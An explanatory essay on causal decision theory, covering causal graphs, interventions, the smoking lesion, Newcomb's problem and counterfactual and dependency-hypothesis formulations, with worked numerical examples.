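# Causal decision theory's treatment of choice as uncaused, and the objections to it

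## Causal graphs, interventions and two test cases

Causal decision theory is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should rate each option by what that option would cause. On its chief rival, evidential decision theory, the agent should rate an option by how well it could expect things to go if it learned that it had taken that option. On both theories, the agent should weigh the possible outcomes by their probabilities and take the option with the highest expected utility, but the theories differ over which probabilities to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theory uses probabilities that depend on the option causally, not merely evidentially.

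For most everyday choices the difference doesn't matter, because an act is correlated mostly with its own effects. It matters when something about the agent causes both the choice and something else the agent cares about. An agent's *makeup* is whatever causes it to choose as it does, such as genes, dispositions, character or, for a machine, a program. In these cases the choice can change the world and is also evidence of how the world already is. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of looking at cat pictures online, which may be a means of procrastinating and also evidence of bad air in the room.

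Causal decision theorists evaluate an act by what it would cause and disregard what it is evidence for. One version of the theory, now called interventionist decision theory, does this by altering a diagram of causes. Before working out the consequences of an act, the agent deletes every causal arrow that leads into its own choice, a step called *the cut* here. The choice then has no cause in the model, though the agent may be certain that it has causes in the world. The objections to the theory's treatment of choice as uncaused are mostly objections to the cut or to what the agent loses by it. Interventionist decision theory developed from a proposal to understand causal decision theory in terms of interventions, which Hitchcock (2016) traces to a 1994 paper by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour.

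### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and on the position of the knob. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is any meat on the grill. A variable's direct causes in the graph are its *parents*. The knob and the igniter are *exogenous*, meaning that they have no parents. An exogenous variable can still have causes that the graph leaves out, such as the thumb that presses the igniter.

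A modeller who draws no arrow between two variables asserts that neither directly causes the other. In the encyclopedia's convention, a modeller who uses only plain arrows also asserts that the graph leaves out no common cause of any two of its variables.

To bring in probability, the modeller attaches to each variable a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete state of the model is then the product of the entries that apply:

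P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × P(x2 | parents of x2) × … × P(xn | parents of xn)

This is the graph's factorisation. A variable without parents simply contributes its own unconditional probability.

The assumption behind the product is the *causal Markov condition*: given its direct causes, a variable is probabilistically independent of everything it does not cause. Once a cook knows the gas level and whether the igniter is down, for instance, the position of the knob is no further help in guessing the flame. The condition can fail. As Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, explains, a theorem of the computer scientist Judea Pearl guarantees it for models in which equations settle every other variable from the exogenous ones, provided that the exogenous variables are independent of one another. If the person who opens the gas also tends to be the person who presses the igniter,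 then two variables in the grill go together with no arrow to account for it, and the guarantee is gone. (Whether the condition should also govern an agent's beliefs about its own choice is a separate and disputed matter.)

A few patterns of arrows come up constantly in the arguments about the cut.

- A *common cause* has arrows to two other variables and makes them correlate: rain wets two neighbouring roofs, so a wet roof on one house is a sign of a wet roof next door.
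- *Screening off* is the disappearance of such a correlation once the common cause is known: to someone who already knows that it rained, the first roof is no further evidence about the second.
- A *collider*, or common effect, has two arrows coming into it: gas and igniter both feed the flame, and to someone who sees that there is no flame, a pressed igniter means that there is no gas.

Colliders are the least intuitive of these. The state of the igniter gives no information about the gas until someone looks at the flame, and then the two become correlated. Learning the value of a common effect can therefore produce a correlation between independent causes, whereas learning the value of a common cause removes a correlation between its effects.

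### Interventions

An intervention sets a variable's value by a means independent of its usual causes and leaves the other causal relationships unchanged. For example, someone could produce a low flame in the grill by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match, whatever the state of the knob and igniter. The modeller represents this by replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = low". If the knob was on high, the gas level remains high after the intervention but the meat comes out rare, because changes travel only forward along the arrows. Randomised drug trials are meant to do the same thing by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance, which normally influence who takes it, no longer do.

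In symbols the intervention is do(X=x), and the formula for its effects differs from the factorisation by one missing term. To find the probabilities of the other variables after do(xj = b), take the product

P(x1 | parents of x1) × … × P(xn | parents of xn), *without* the factor P(xj | parents of xj),

and put b for xj wherever xj appears among the parents of something else. The missing factor is the one that described how xj responds to its causes. Under an intervention it no longer responds to them.

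Pearl illustrates the mistake that this avoids in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*. My neighbour's roof gets wet whenever mine does, and hosing my roof makes it wet, but it doesn't follow that hosing my roof wets my neighbour's. On a graph with rain as the common cause, the probability that my neighbour's roof is wet is high given that mine is wet, but given do(my roof wet) it is only the ordinary chance of rain. According to Huber, an observer learns that something is so, while someone who intervenes learns that it has been *made* so.

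*Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, a companion note by Huber, adds a result on which much of the later argument depends. If the original probabilities satisfied the causal Markov condition for the original graph, then the probabilities after the intervention satisfy it for the graph with the arrows into the chosen variable deleted. The chosen variable has no parents in that second graph, so the condition makes it unconditionally independent of everything it does not cause. When the variable is an agent's choice, this is the independence that deleting the arrows is meant to secure, and the probabilities of the agent's genes, character and past stay the same whichever act it considers.

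### Two formulas for expected utility

Write U(o) for the utility of an outcome o. Evidential decision theory gives an act *a* the value

Σ P(o | a) U(o),

summing over the possible outcomes. Interventionist decision theory gives it the value

Σ P(o | do(a)) U(o).

The second formula treats the agent's options as interventions on its own choice, which is a substantive claim and needs reasons of its own.

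Everitt and colleagues make the difference easier to see by separating out a hidden state *s*, meaning some fact that the agent cannot observe and that may influence both its act and the outcome. The two probabilities expand as follows:

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | s, a) P(s | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) P(s)

where the sums run over the hidden states. The first factor is the same in both lines. Everything on which the two theories disagree is in the second, where an evidential agent uses the probability of the hidden state given the act and a causal agent uses the probability it had anyway. If the agent already knows the hidden state, the two lines coincide and so do the recommendations.

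An agent using the causal formula can still learn from evidence. It first conditions on what it has observed, then cuts the act off from its causes. If it has observed *x*, it weights each hidden state by P(s | x) instead of P(s), and only the act under consideration is excluded as evidence about the state. Everitt and colleagues write the rule this way, as do Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) in *Functional Decision Theory*, with a do-operation on the act and ordinary conditioning on the observations.

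The probabilities alone also do not determine the answer, because the do-operator is defined only relative to a causal graph, and two graphs can fit the same correlations while giving different values to do(a). Everitt and colleagues point out that if a modeller treats the hidden state as part of the background randomness, the evidential agent's verdicts stay the same but the causal agent's can change. They consider how to decide what belongs in the hidden state an open question.

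### The smoking lesion

The standard case for the causal rule is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless and is correlated with cancer only because a lesion causes both a liking for cigarettes and the disease. An agent who cannot tell whether it has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to a 1980 book by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The graph has arrows from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, but none between smoking and cancer.

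Suppose that a fifth of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80 per cent smoke and 90 per cent get cancer; of those who don't, 20 per cent smoke and 10 per cent get cancer. Smoking is worth +5 to the agent and cancer −100. In a population of a thousand, the numbers come out like this:

| | Smoke | Abstain | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the lesion | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Do not have it | 160 | 640 | 800 |
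| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |
| Get cancer | 160 | 100 | 260 |

Half of the smokers have the lesion. The cancers among them are 90 per cent of 160 and 10 per cent of another 160, that is 144 and 16, so P(cancer | smoke) = 160/320 = 0.50. Among those who abstain the cancers are 36 and 64, and P(cancer | abstain) = 100/680, or about 0.147. The evidential values are therefore

smoke: 5 − 100 × 0.50 = −45

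abstain: −100 × 0.147 = −14.7

and an evidential agent, at least one that conditions on nothing except its act, abstains. It gives up a harmless pleasure in order to avoid being the sort of person who has the lesion, which it either is or isn't already.

For the causal values, delete the arrow from lesion to smoking. The factorisation was P(lesion) × P(smoke | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion), and the middle factor drops out. What remains is

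P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

and P(cancer | do(abstain)) is the same sum. So smoking has the value 5 − 26 = −21 and abstaining −26. The causal agent smokes, and would do so for any frequency of the lesion, since the frequency adds the same amount to both sides.

The figure 0.26, in the bottom right corner of the table, is the cancer rate in the whole population. A randomised trial that used a coin flip to settle who smoked would find the same rate in each of its arms. Among people who decide to smoke in the ordinary way, the rate is 0.50. A causal agent that is about to smoke and has no other evidence uses a 26 per cent risk of cancer to evaluate smoking, even though it knows that half of the people who make the same choice get cancer. Defenders of the theory think this is correct, because the purpose of the 0.26 is to compare two acts and the comparison is right.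 Critics object that the agent ignores something it knows about itself.

The gap is stranger when past acts count as evidence, as they do in the sequential version of causal decision theory that Everitt and colleagues develop. Suppose the agent also smoked yesterday, and that one day's choice is independent of the next among people with the same lesion status. Yesterday's cigarette raises the probability of the lesion from 0.2 to 0.5 and the probability of cancer to 0.50, whatever the agent does today. Smoking today has a value of −45 and abstaining −50, so the agent smokes again. Today's cigarette does not change the estimated probability of the lesion while the agent is deciding whether to smoke it, but it will tomorrow, when it is a past act.

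Some writers prefer a version without tobacco, since smoking really does cause lung cancer. Everitt and colleagues use a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. An agent must decide whether to pet a kitten that cannot infect them. Everitt and colleagues give the parasite a prior probability of one half and assume that 80 per cent of infected agents and 20 per cent of healthy ones pet the kitten. If petting is worth 1 and infection −10, the evidential values are −7 for petting the kitten and −2 for leaving it alone, while the causal values are −4 and −5. As in the smoking case, evidential decision theory recommends abstaining and causal decision theory does not.

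### Newcomb's problem

The standard case against the causal rule is older. Robert Nozick presented it in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he designed it to make the principle of dominance (prefer an act that does better whatever the circumstances) conflict with another standard principle of choice, maximising expected utility.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if she predicted two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will change what is in the box.

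The graph starts from the agent's makeup, which has arrows to the prediction and to the agent's choice. The makeup affects the prediction because the predictor bases her forecast on what the agent is like. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of the box, and the contents and the choice each have an arrow to the payoff. No arrow goes from the choice to the prediction or the contents, and the correlation between choice and contents is due entirely to the makeup.

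On the evidential formula, with dollars standing in for utility:

one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

The evidential agent takes one box, and on these payoffs would still do so with any predictor more than 50.05 per cent accurate. Everitt and colleagues argue that weaker versions of the problem are fairly common, for example when employers predict whether an employee will prove trustworthy.

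Deleting the arrow from makeup to choice gives both acts the same probability, *p*, that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*p*. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by 1,000 whatever *p* is, and the predictor's accuracy does not enter the calculation. At *p* = 0.5, the figure Everitt and colleagues use, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000.

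The causal agent therefore takes both boxes, and usually finds the opaque one empty. A predictor who understands the agent can foresee this choice. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the agent can foresee it too, so its own *p* should be low. Philosophers have never agreed on whether the result discredits the theory. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent of 931 responses favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent favoured one-boxing.

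The two test cases, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, have the same causal graph. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) with the insight that relabeling turns one into the other. The lesion corresponds to a two-boxer's makeup, smoking to taking both boxes, and cancer to the empty box. The numbers also match if smoking is worth 1,000, escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000, and the lesion's effects are set at 99 per cent. A causal agent smokes for the same reason that it takes both boxes, and an evidential agent that abstains from smoking does so for the same reason that it takes one box. Many people would like to smoke in one case and take one box in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think these people are right, and that a causal graph leaves out what distinguishes a predictor from a lesion.

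The second test case involves blackmail. An honest blackmailer who is good at predicting people finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: the house is sound and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner will refuse. Termites and the owner's disposition to pay are initially unrelated. Both influence whether the letter is sent, which makes the letter a collider, so its arrival makes them correlated. Among owners who receive it, those who pay have sound houses, so an evidential agent who receives the letter pays. A causal agent first conditions on the letter to get a probability of termites, then cuts the causal links into its own choice, which holds that probability fixed whether it pays or refuses. It refuses because paying could only lose it $1,000.

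## The view that a choice is an intervention

Pearl's defence of treating an agent's options as interventions starts from a distinction between two ways of looking at the same piece of behaviour.

### Acts and actions

*Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* (2013), the fourth chapter of the online edition of Pearl's *Causality*, begins with how actions differ from observations. Pearl uses *act* for behaviour seen from outside, which has causes like any other event and which an onlooker can predict or treat as evidence about the person who performed it. He uses *action* for behaviour seen from inside, as one of several options open to someone who is still deciding. If a woman goes to the doctor, for example, her neighbour may reasonably infer that she is unwell, but she would be foolish to stay at home in the hope of making herself less likely to be ill.

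Pearl turned the lesson into a rhyme, which he repeats in a set of lecture slides. Whatever evidence an act gives about the motives behind it, writes Pearl, in *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, "should never be used to help one decide" whether to choose that act. The slides also contain a medical example that shows how someone could go wrong by ignoring the rule. It concerns eighty patients, half of whom took a drug:

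| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who recovered | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women who recovered | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All who recovered | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Men and women each recovered less often with the drug than without it, yet overall, patients who took the drug recovered more often than those who didn't. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because men are more likely than women both to recover and to take the drug, so taking the drug is evidence of being a man.

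Now suppose that a doctor must decide for a new patient whose sex is not on record. Conditioning on the treatment alone favours the drug, by 0.5 to 0.4. If the doctor deletes the arrow from sex to treatment, the chance that the patient is a man stays at one half whatever the doctor prescribes, and the comparison comes out the other way:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

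This seems plainly right, because a prescription can't make the patient any more likely to be male. Pearl then keeps the same figures but supposes that the two groups differ in blood pressure instead of sex, and that the drug works partly by changing blood pressure. Moving patients from one group to the other is now part of the drug's effect, so the combined row is the one to consult, and the drug is worth taking. Since identical statistics can support opposite decisions, Pearl concludes that the decision must rest on causal considerations.

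The example is easy partly because the doctor doesn't know the patient's sex, so it doesn't influence the prescription, although it did influence who took the drug in the original data. Newcomb's problem is harder because the agent belongs to the same population as the people whose choices the predictor has been forecasting, and whatever made their choices predictable may well influence the agent's choice too. Under Pearl's rule, the agent would disregard this. Whether that is justified seems to depend on whether the agent's choice is an intervention, as the doctor's was.

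### Meek and Glymour's diagnosis

Meek and Glymour argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists is about that question. They say both camps can follow the same rule, to maximise expected utility conditional on what one does, but differ over which event to condition on. It could be the event itself, such as my taking one box, or a separate event, an action to bring the first one about.

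The philosopher Reuben Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, reconstructs their argument from the causal Markov condition. In outline it has four steps.

1. Take the causal graph of the problem and add a variable for the intervention. This variable is exogenous, it can set the act to any of its possible values, and it affects other things only by way of the act.
2. Look at the paths that connect the intervention to the agent's makeup. On each of them the act is a collider, so the path carries no correlation as long as the agent has no evidence about the act or its effects.
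3. By the Markov condition, the intervention is independent of everything that the act does not affect. The act itself may still be correlated with those things.
4. An agent that conditions on the intervention therefore gives the makeup and the prediction the same probabilities whichever option it considers. The evidential formula now yields the causal theorist's values.

A hypothetical population shows how this view leads to two-boxing. A thousand people face Newcomb's problem. Half have a makeup that disposes them to take one box, half have a makeup that disposes them to take both, and the predictor identifies everyone's makeup without error. Makeup determines the choice for 980 of them. For the other 20, ten from each group, something unrelated to makeup determines the choice, and it leads to taking one box as often as both.

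| | One-box, and it is full | One-box, and it is empty | Two-box, and it is full | Two-box, and it is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup settles the choice | 490 | 0 | 0 | 490 |
| An intervention settles it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone | 495 | 5 | 5 | 495 |

The predictor is right about 99 per cent of people. Among those who take one box, 495 out of 500 find it full, so the evidential values are the same as before and favour one-boxing. Among those who *intervene* to take one box, only 5 out of 10 find it full, and the same is true of those who intervene to take both. Conditional on intervening, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The two calculations differ only in the event on which the agent conditions.

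If this is right, neither side has a mistaken theory of rationality. In a passage that Stern (2019) quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, Meek and Glymour write that the two sides recommend different decisions because "they differ about whether an action is an intervention". According to Stern, they take no stand on whether agents should represent themselves as intervening. The formal half of their proposal has some independent support, since Huber also argues that probabilities after an intervention can be understood as conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

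The proposal has an obvious appeal for a causal decision theorist. The philosopher David Papineau, in a 2001 paper that Stern also quotes, thought that the evidential advice to do what makes desired results most probable needed no further justification. "Doesn't everybody want it to be probable that they will get what they want?" he asked. Causal decision theorists had appeared to be denying this. With Meek and Glymour's help they can agree with it and still take both boxes. (Stern finds two gaps in the derivation, one for agents with foreknowledge of their choice's effects and one for agents unsure of the objective chances, and both bear on whether the cut guarantees independence.)

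### Choosing for the case in which one intervenes

However, an agent facing Newcomb's problem has little reason to believe that it is intervening. In the invented population, the predictor does no better than a coin toss with people who intervene, but she is right 99 per cent of the time overall, and the agent has no special reason to think it is one of her failures. If it knows nothing more about itself, it should assign a probability of 0.98 to being one of the 980 people whose makeup determines their choice.

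Stern describes a reply available to the interventionist. A choice is genuine only if it is causally autonomous from the other factors under consideration, which in practice means only if it is correctly represented as an intervention. The norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. An agent in Newcomb's problem may therefore be nearly certain that its choice is not genuine, and may accept everything the predictor's record implies about people like itself. When it deliberates, it should still set aside the possibility that its choice is not genuine and "choose only for your intervening self", as Stern puts it. On this view, the agent should two-box because two-boxing is better whenever its choice is genuine.

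This is sensible. A driver who suspects that her steering column has snapped should keep steering towards the road. If it has snapped, turning the wheel makes no difference, so she may as well assume that it hasn't. The restriction to autonomous choices also has some basis in common sense. Stern starts from the idea that if the existing chances incline someone towards an option, the choice is not fully that person's own.

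The comparison with the driver is imperfect. When the steering column has snapped, turning the wheel left is not even a sign that the car will go left. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, everyone whose makeup settles the choice and who takes one box finds a million dollars in it. The interventionist can answer that this is only good news about those people, and that their choice did not bring it about. This answer is coherent but familiar to one-boxers, who will object that the agent must now set aside 98 per cent of the possibilities to reach it.

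The premise about genuineness is where I'd expect most resistance, if a one-boxer were speaking. Plenty of people think that a generous person's gift is most fully her own when it flows from her character, and on that conception a choice can be genuine and still have its causes in the model. Stern grants that the rule itself is neutral here. His formula for the value of an option x is

Σ P(y | decide(x)) V(decide(x), y),

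where y ranges over the possible states and V is the value of so deciding in that state. If deciding must be an intervention, the formula gives two-boxing. On a thinner conception of deciding it gives one-boxing. So the retort won't convert anyone who holds the thinner conception. It does show that a two-boxer can admit to being predictable without contradiction, which is more than critics of the view might expect.

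### Believing that one intervenes, and reasoning as if one did

One can hold that options are interventions without holding that agents should believe they intervene. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock presents the thesis as a claim about how causal decision theory "should be understood", and so about what it tells an agent to calculate, which leaves open what the agent must believe about the origins of its own choice. He considers only agents who are certain of a single causal model and whose degrees of belief match its probabilities, so the difficulty about uncertain chances does not come up.

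A recent model shows in detail how an agent could reason as if it intervened while knowing that its choice has causes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents the smoking lesion by a set of equations, one for each variable. The equation for smoking is

A := f(G, ε),

where A is whether the person smokes, G is whether the person has the lesion, and ε stands for everything else that determines smoking. Sjölander then adds two further variables, one for the decision theory that the agent follows and the other for the agent's subjective model of its situation. A causal agent takes the act with the highest expected utility under a hypothetical intervention, as its subjective model represents it. The choice thus has causes within the full model, including the agent's own theory and beliefs. The intervention occurs only in the agent's calculation, where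 it strikes out the equation for A and tries each option in turn.

An agent that treats its choice as an intervention does not deceive itself about what will happen to it. These models have a property that statisticians call *consistency*. Under this property, an intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves everything else as it was. If a man is going to smoke, then what would happen to him under an intervention to smoke is what will happen to him. The pretence matters only because the agent doesn't know which person it is and has to average over the people it might be. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention averages over everybody, so the causal agent in the smoking lesion case uses the cancer rate of the whole population even when it is about to smoke.

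Interventionists therefore face a trade-off. An agent that sincerely believes it is intervening can use its actual conditional probabilities, and can say with Papineau that it is doing what makes good results most probable. But in Newcomb's problem that belief looks unreasonable. An agent that only reasons as if it intervened doesn't need the belief, but it uses a probability of 0.5 that the box is full, while its actual probability, given that it takes one box, is 0.99. Its choice no longer makes good results most probable by its own probabilities. This loses the reconciliation that Meek and Glymour offered, because the interventionist again disagrees with the evidential theorist about the norm.

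The genuine-choice retort tries to avoid both costs. An agent that conditions on genuinely deciding is using a conditional probability that it really has, and it needn't think it likely that it is genuinely deciding. It only has to allow that it might be. (If its makeup determines its choice completely, even that may be too much to ask, which is a question about what deliberation requires of an agent.)

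### Three senses of "uncaused"

Critics sometimes say that causal decision theory treats a choice as an "uncaused cause". The phrase covers three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the choice is *exogenous in the model*, which Sjölander glosses as essentially "not explained" by it. This only describes how someone has drawn the graph.

A stronger claim is that the choice is *independent of the factors under consideration*. It may have causes, but none of them also causes the prediction, the lesion or anything else in the problem that the choice doesn't affect. The genuine-choice retort requires this kind of autonomy. The claim is about the world, so it can be false however anyone draws the graph. Finally, someone might claim that the choice is *uncaused in the world*, so that nothing in the past brought it about.

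An action can be independent of other factors and still have a cause. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz imagines a trial of a substance that health-conscious people tend to take. Participants take it because the experimenters pay them to, and the payment has nothing to do with how much they care about their health. Their taking the substance is therefore an intervention in the technical sense, even though the payment causes it.

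A choice can also be exogenous in the model without being independent, because leaving out an arrow doesn't remove a correlation. If a graph of Newcomb's problem omits the agent's makeup, for example, the choice has no parents but is still correlated with the prediction. Sjölander's remedy is to add common causes to the model as variables, which makes it more reasonable to treat the remaining unlisted causes as independent of one another.

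An agent that reasons as if it were intervening needs only exogeneity, and only in the altered graph it uses for its calculation. An agent that believes it is intervening, or that chooses for the case in which it is intervening, needs independence. Neither needs an uncaused choice. Pearl denies that there are any, but he thinks a choice can be treated as free even though it is a physical process. His slides describe free will as an illusion that calls for a computational explanation. He asks what mental activity produces the illusion, how people survive the distortion it brings, and what computational use it might have.

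Taken literally, "uncaused cause" is therefore a poor description of the view. Critics have a better target in independence, which the choice in Newcomb's problem seems to lack, because the predictor succeeds by detecting what the choice comes from. Independence is also not enough to make a choice the agent's own. Schwarz points out that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles could move its hand in a way unrelated to the agent's disposition. These would technically be interventions, but nobody would call them the agent's decisions.

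### Acts that influence nothing

The case for interventions has so far relied on problems in which a choice and an outcome share a cause. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, defends interventionist decision theory with examples in which an agent's best option is one that will not influence the outcome it cares about. These examples involve no predictors or lesions.

Suppose a patient left alone has a 60 per cent chance of recovery. The doctor can give a placebo, which does nothing, or a drug, which would reduce the chance to 40 per cent. The doctor makes a very ordinary inference: the placebo is better because it won't affect recovery, while the drug would make it less likely.

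Now try to state it in conditional probabilities alone. The natural way to say that the placebo has no influence is to say that recovery is independent of it:

P(recovery | placebo) = P(recovery)

But the unconditional probability on the right is an average over the things the doctor might do:

P(recovery) = P(recovery | placebo) P(placebo) + P(recovery | drug) P(drug)

If the doctor is equally likely to do either, the average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The probability given the placebo is 0.6, so on this measure the placebo *raises* the chance of recovery. The same is true whenever there is some chance that the doctor gives the drug, because one value in a group can't equal the group's average if all the others are lower. Vassend concludes that, under evidential decision theory, an act that the agent doesn't think influences the desired outcome can never be the best one.

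In many other problems, evidential decision theorists can imitate causal reasoning by holding fixed whatever confounds the correlation between act and outcome, such as the gene in a smoking case. Vassend argues that this doesn't work here. The likely reason is that the same averaging holds within each group of patients, however finely one divides them. An interventionist avoids this problem because no law of probability requires the probability of recovery when nobody intervenes to be an average of the probabilities after each intervention. The probability of recovery is 0.6 when nobody intervenes, 0.6 after do(placebo), and 0.4 after do(drug).

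An evidential decision theorist would give the placebo anyway, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. The complaint is about the reasoning, not the verdict, and Vassend gives three reasons why the reasoning should matter to a theory of choice. First, if each side may justify its probabilities in any way it likes, the difference between the two theories vanishes. Second, agents often lack precise probabilities, and in some of those cases they will have to decide by this kind of inference. Third, a complete theory of rational action should arguably capture why one act is better than another, as well as which one is better.

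The force of this argument depends on how much one expects from a decision theory, and someone who wants only correct verdicts can dismiss it. The argument doesn't require a solution to Newcomb's problem, which is an advantage, but for the same reason it can't show that the agent in Newcomb's problem intervenes. The doctor's inference requires some measure of an act's influence that conditional probability doesn't supply, and causal decision theorists had proposed such measures well before Meek and Glymour introduced interventions to the subject.

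## The view that causal decision theory needs no cut

The founders of causal decision theory stated it without causal graphs. They started from claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and their formulas don't require the choice to be uncaused.

### Counterfactuals that do not run backwards

In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested a small change to the evidential formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability of a conditional: if the agent performed the act, the state would obtain. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the idea and made it public. Write A □→ O for "if the agent did A, outcome O would result", and V(O) for how much the agent values O. The utility of A is then

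Σ P(A □→ O) V(O).

Gibbard and Harper kept the evidential formula as well, but only as a measure of how welcome the news of an act would be.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses. The probability that the box would be full if the agent took only that box is therefore the probability that it is full, and the same is true for taking both. So the expected payoff of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher.

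This result depends on how one reads the conditional. Suppose the predictor never errs, and someone has just taken both boxes and received $1,000. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, notes that many people can hear two conflicting claims as true. The first is that if he had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and he would be a millionaire. The second is that if he had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected him to take both, and he would have nothing. Gibbard and Harper need the second claim. The first *backtracks*, which means that it runs from the act back to its causes and then forward again to the box.

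English doesn't clearly favour the reading of counterfactuals that Gibbard and Harper want. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about sleeping for eight hours and who got up at eight. It is natural to say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. The same paper allows, however, that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate their reading. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, offers a reason for wanting it. A football coach watching the tape of a lost game may wonder how things would have gone if he had called a run instead of a pass. Asking what would have had to happen earlier for him to call a run wouldn't help him call better plays. He should hold the circumstances of the call fixed and ask what would have followed from calling a run.

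A sceptic may suspect that this view still relies on a cut. If the man's makeup led him to take both boxes, then to assess the second claim we must imagine the same past followed by a different act, which is very like imagining an intervention. Many writers now evaluate such conditionals by asking what would hold in a causal model after an intervention. Lewis instead ranked possible worlds by similarity, which meant allowing small breaches of the laws of nature. The sceptic has a point, but the cut occurs only within the supposition. An agent can use Gibbard and Harper's formula while being certain that its makeup is producing its choice, much like the agent in Sjölander's model that only reasons as if it intervened.

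Chance raises a separate difficulty. Suppose someone offers you a $100 ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you bought it, you would certainly lose either $99 or $100. But if nothing settles how the coin would land, it may be false that you would lose $99 if you bought the ticket, and also false that you would lose $100. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the formula values buying the ticket at zero, the same as not buying it. Gallow uses this example to explain why later causal decision theorists wanted something more general.

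### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's solution was to average over *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. Exactly one such hypothesis is true, and the agent usually doesn't know which. Brian Skyrms had a similar proposal, in which the hypotheses are full specifications of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence. Write Cr for the agent's *credence*, or degree of belief. Both philosophers' theories give an act A the value

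EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × Σ Cr(O | A and K) V(O),

where the outer sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K and the inner sum over the outcomes O. The agent takes each hypothesis in turn, works out how well A would do if that hypothesis were true, and then averages the results using its present credence in each hypothesis. The coin is no longer a problem. If the agent is sure that the ticket has an even chance of paying, its value is 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100), or −99.5.

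The hypotheses have to concern dependence, because other ways of dividing up the possibilities give bad advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a student who reasons that he shouldn't study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. Suppose passing is worth 100 to him and studying costs 10. If he treats "I pass" and "I fail" as the hypotheses and gives passing a fixed credence *p*, studying is worth 100*p* − 10 and not studying is worth 100*p*, so not studying always has the higher value. His dependency hypotheses are instead that he passes if and only if he studies, that he passes regardless, and that he fails regardless. With credences of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, studying is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20.

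An act can cause an outcome that does not depend on it. Gallow discusses a person who wants a window broken and sees that someone else's rock is about to break it. If she throws her own rock, it will deflect the first one and break the window itself. Her throw would cause the breakage, but the window breaks whether she throws or not, so on the true dependency hypothesis she gains nothing by throwing and tires her arm. According to Gallow, causal decision theory is causal in the sense that an agent should care about what it can influence, which is not always the same as what its act would cause.

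An evidential agent weights each hypothesis K by Cr(K | A), whereas a causal agent weights it by Cr(K). Everitt and colleagues draw the same distinction with their hidden state. The founders of causal decision theory reached it without deleting an arrow. A causal agent still treats its act as evidence within each hypothesis but, as Rabinowicz (2009) explains in *Letters from Long Ago*, not as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

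### Newcomb's problem with the makeup left in place

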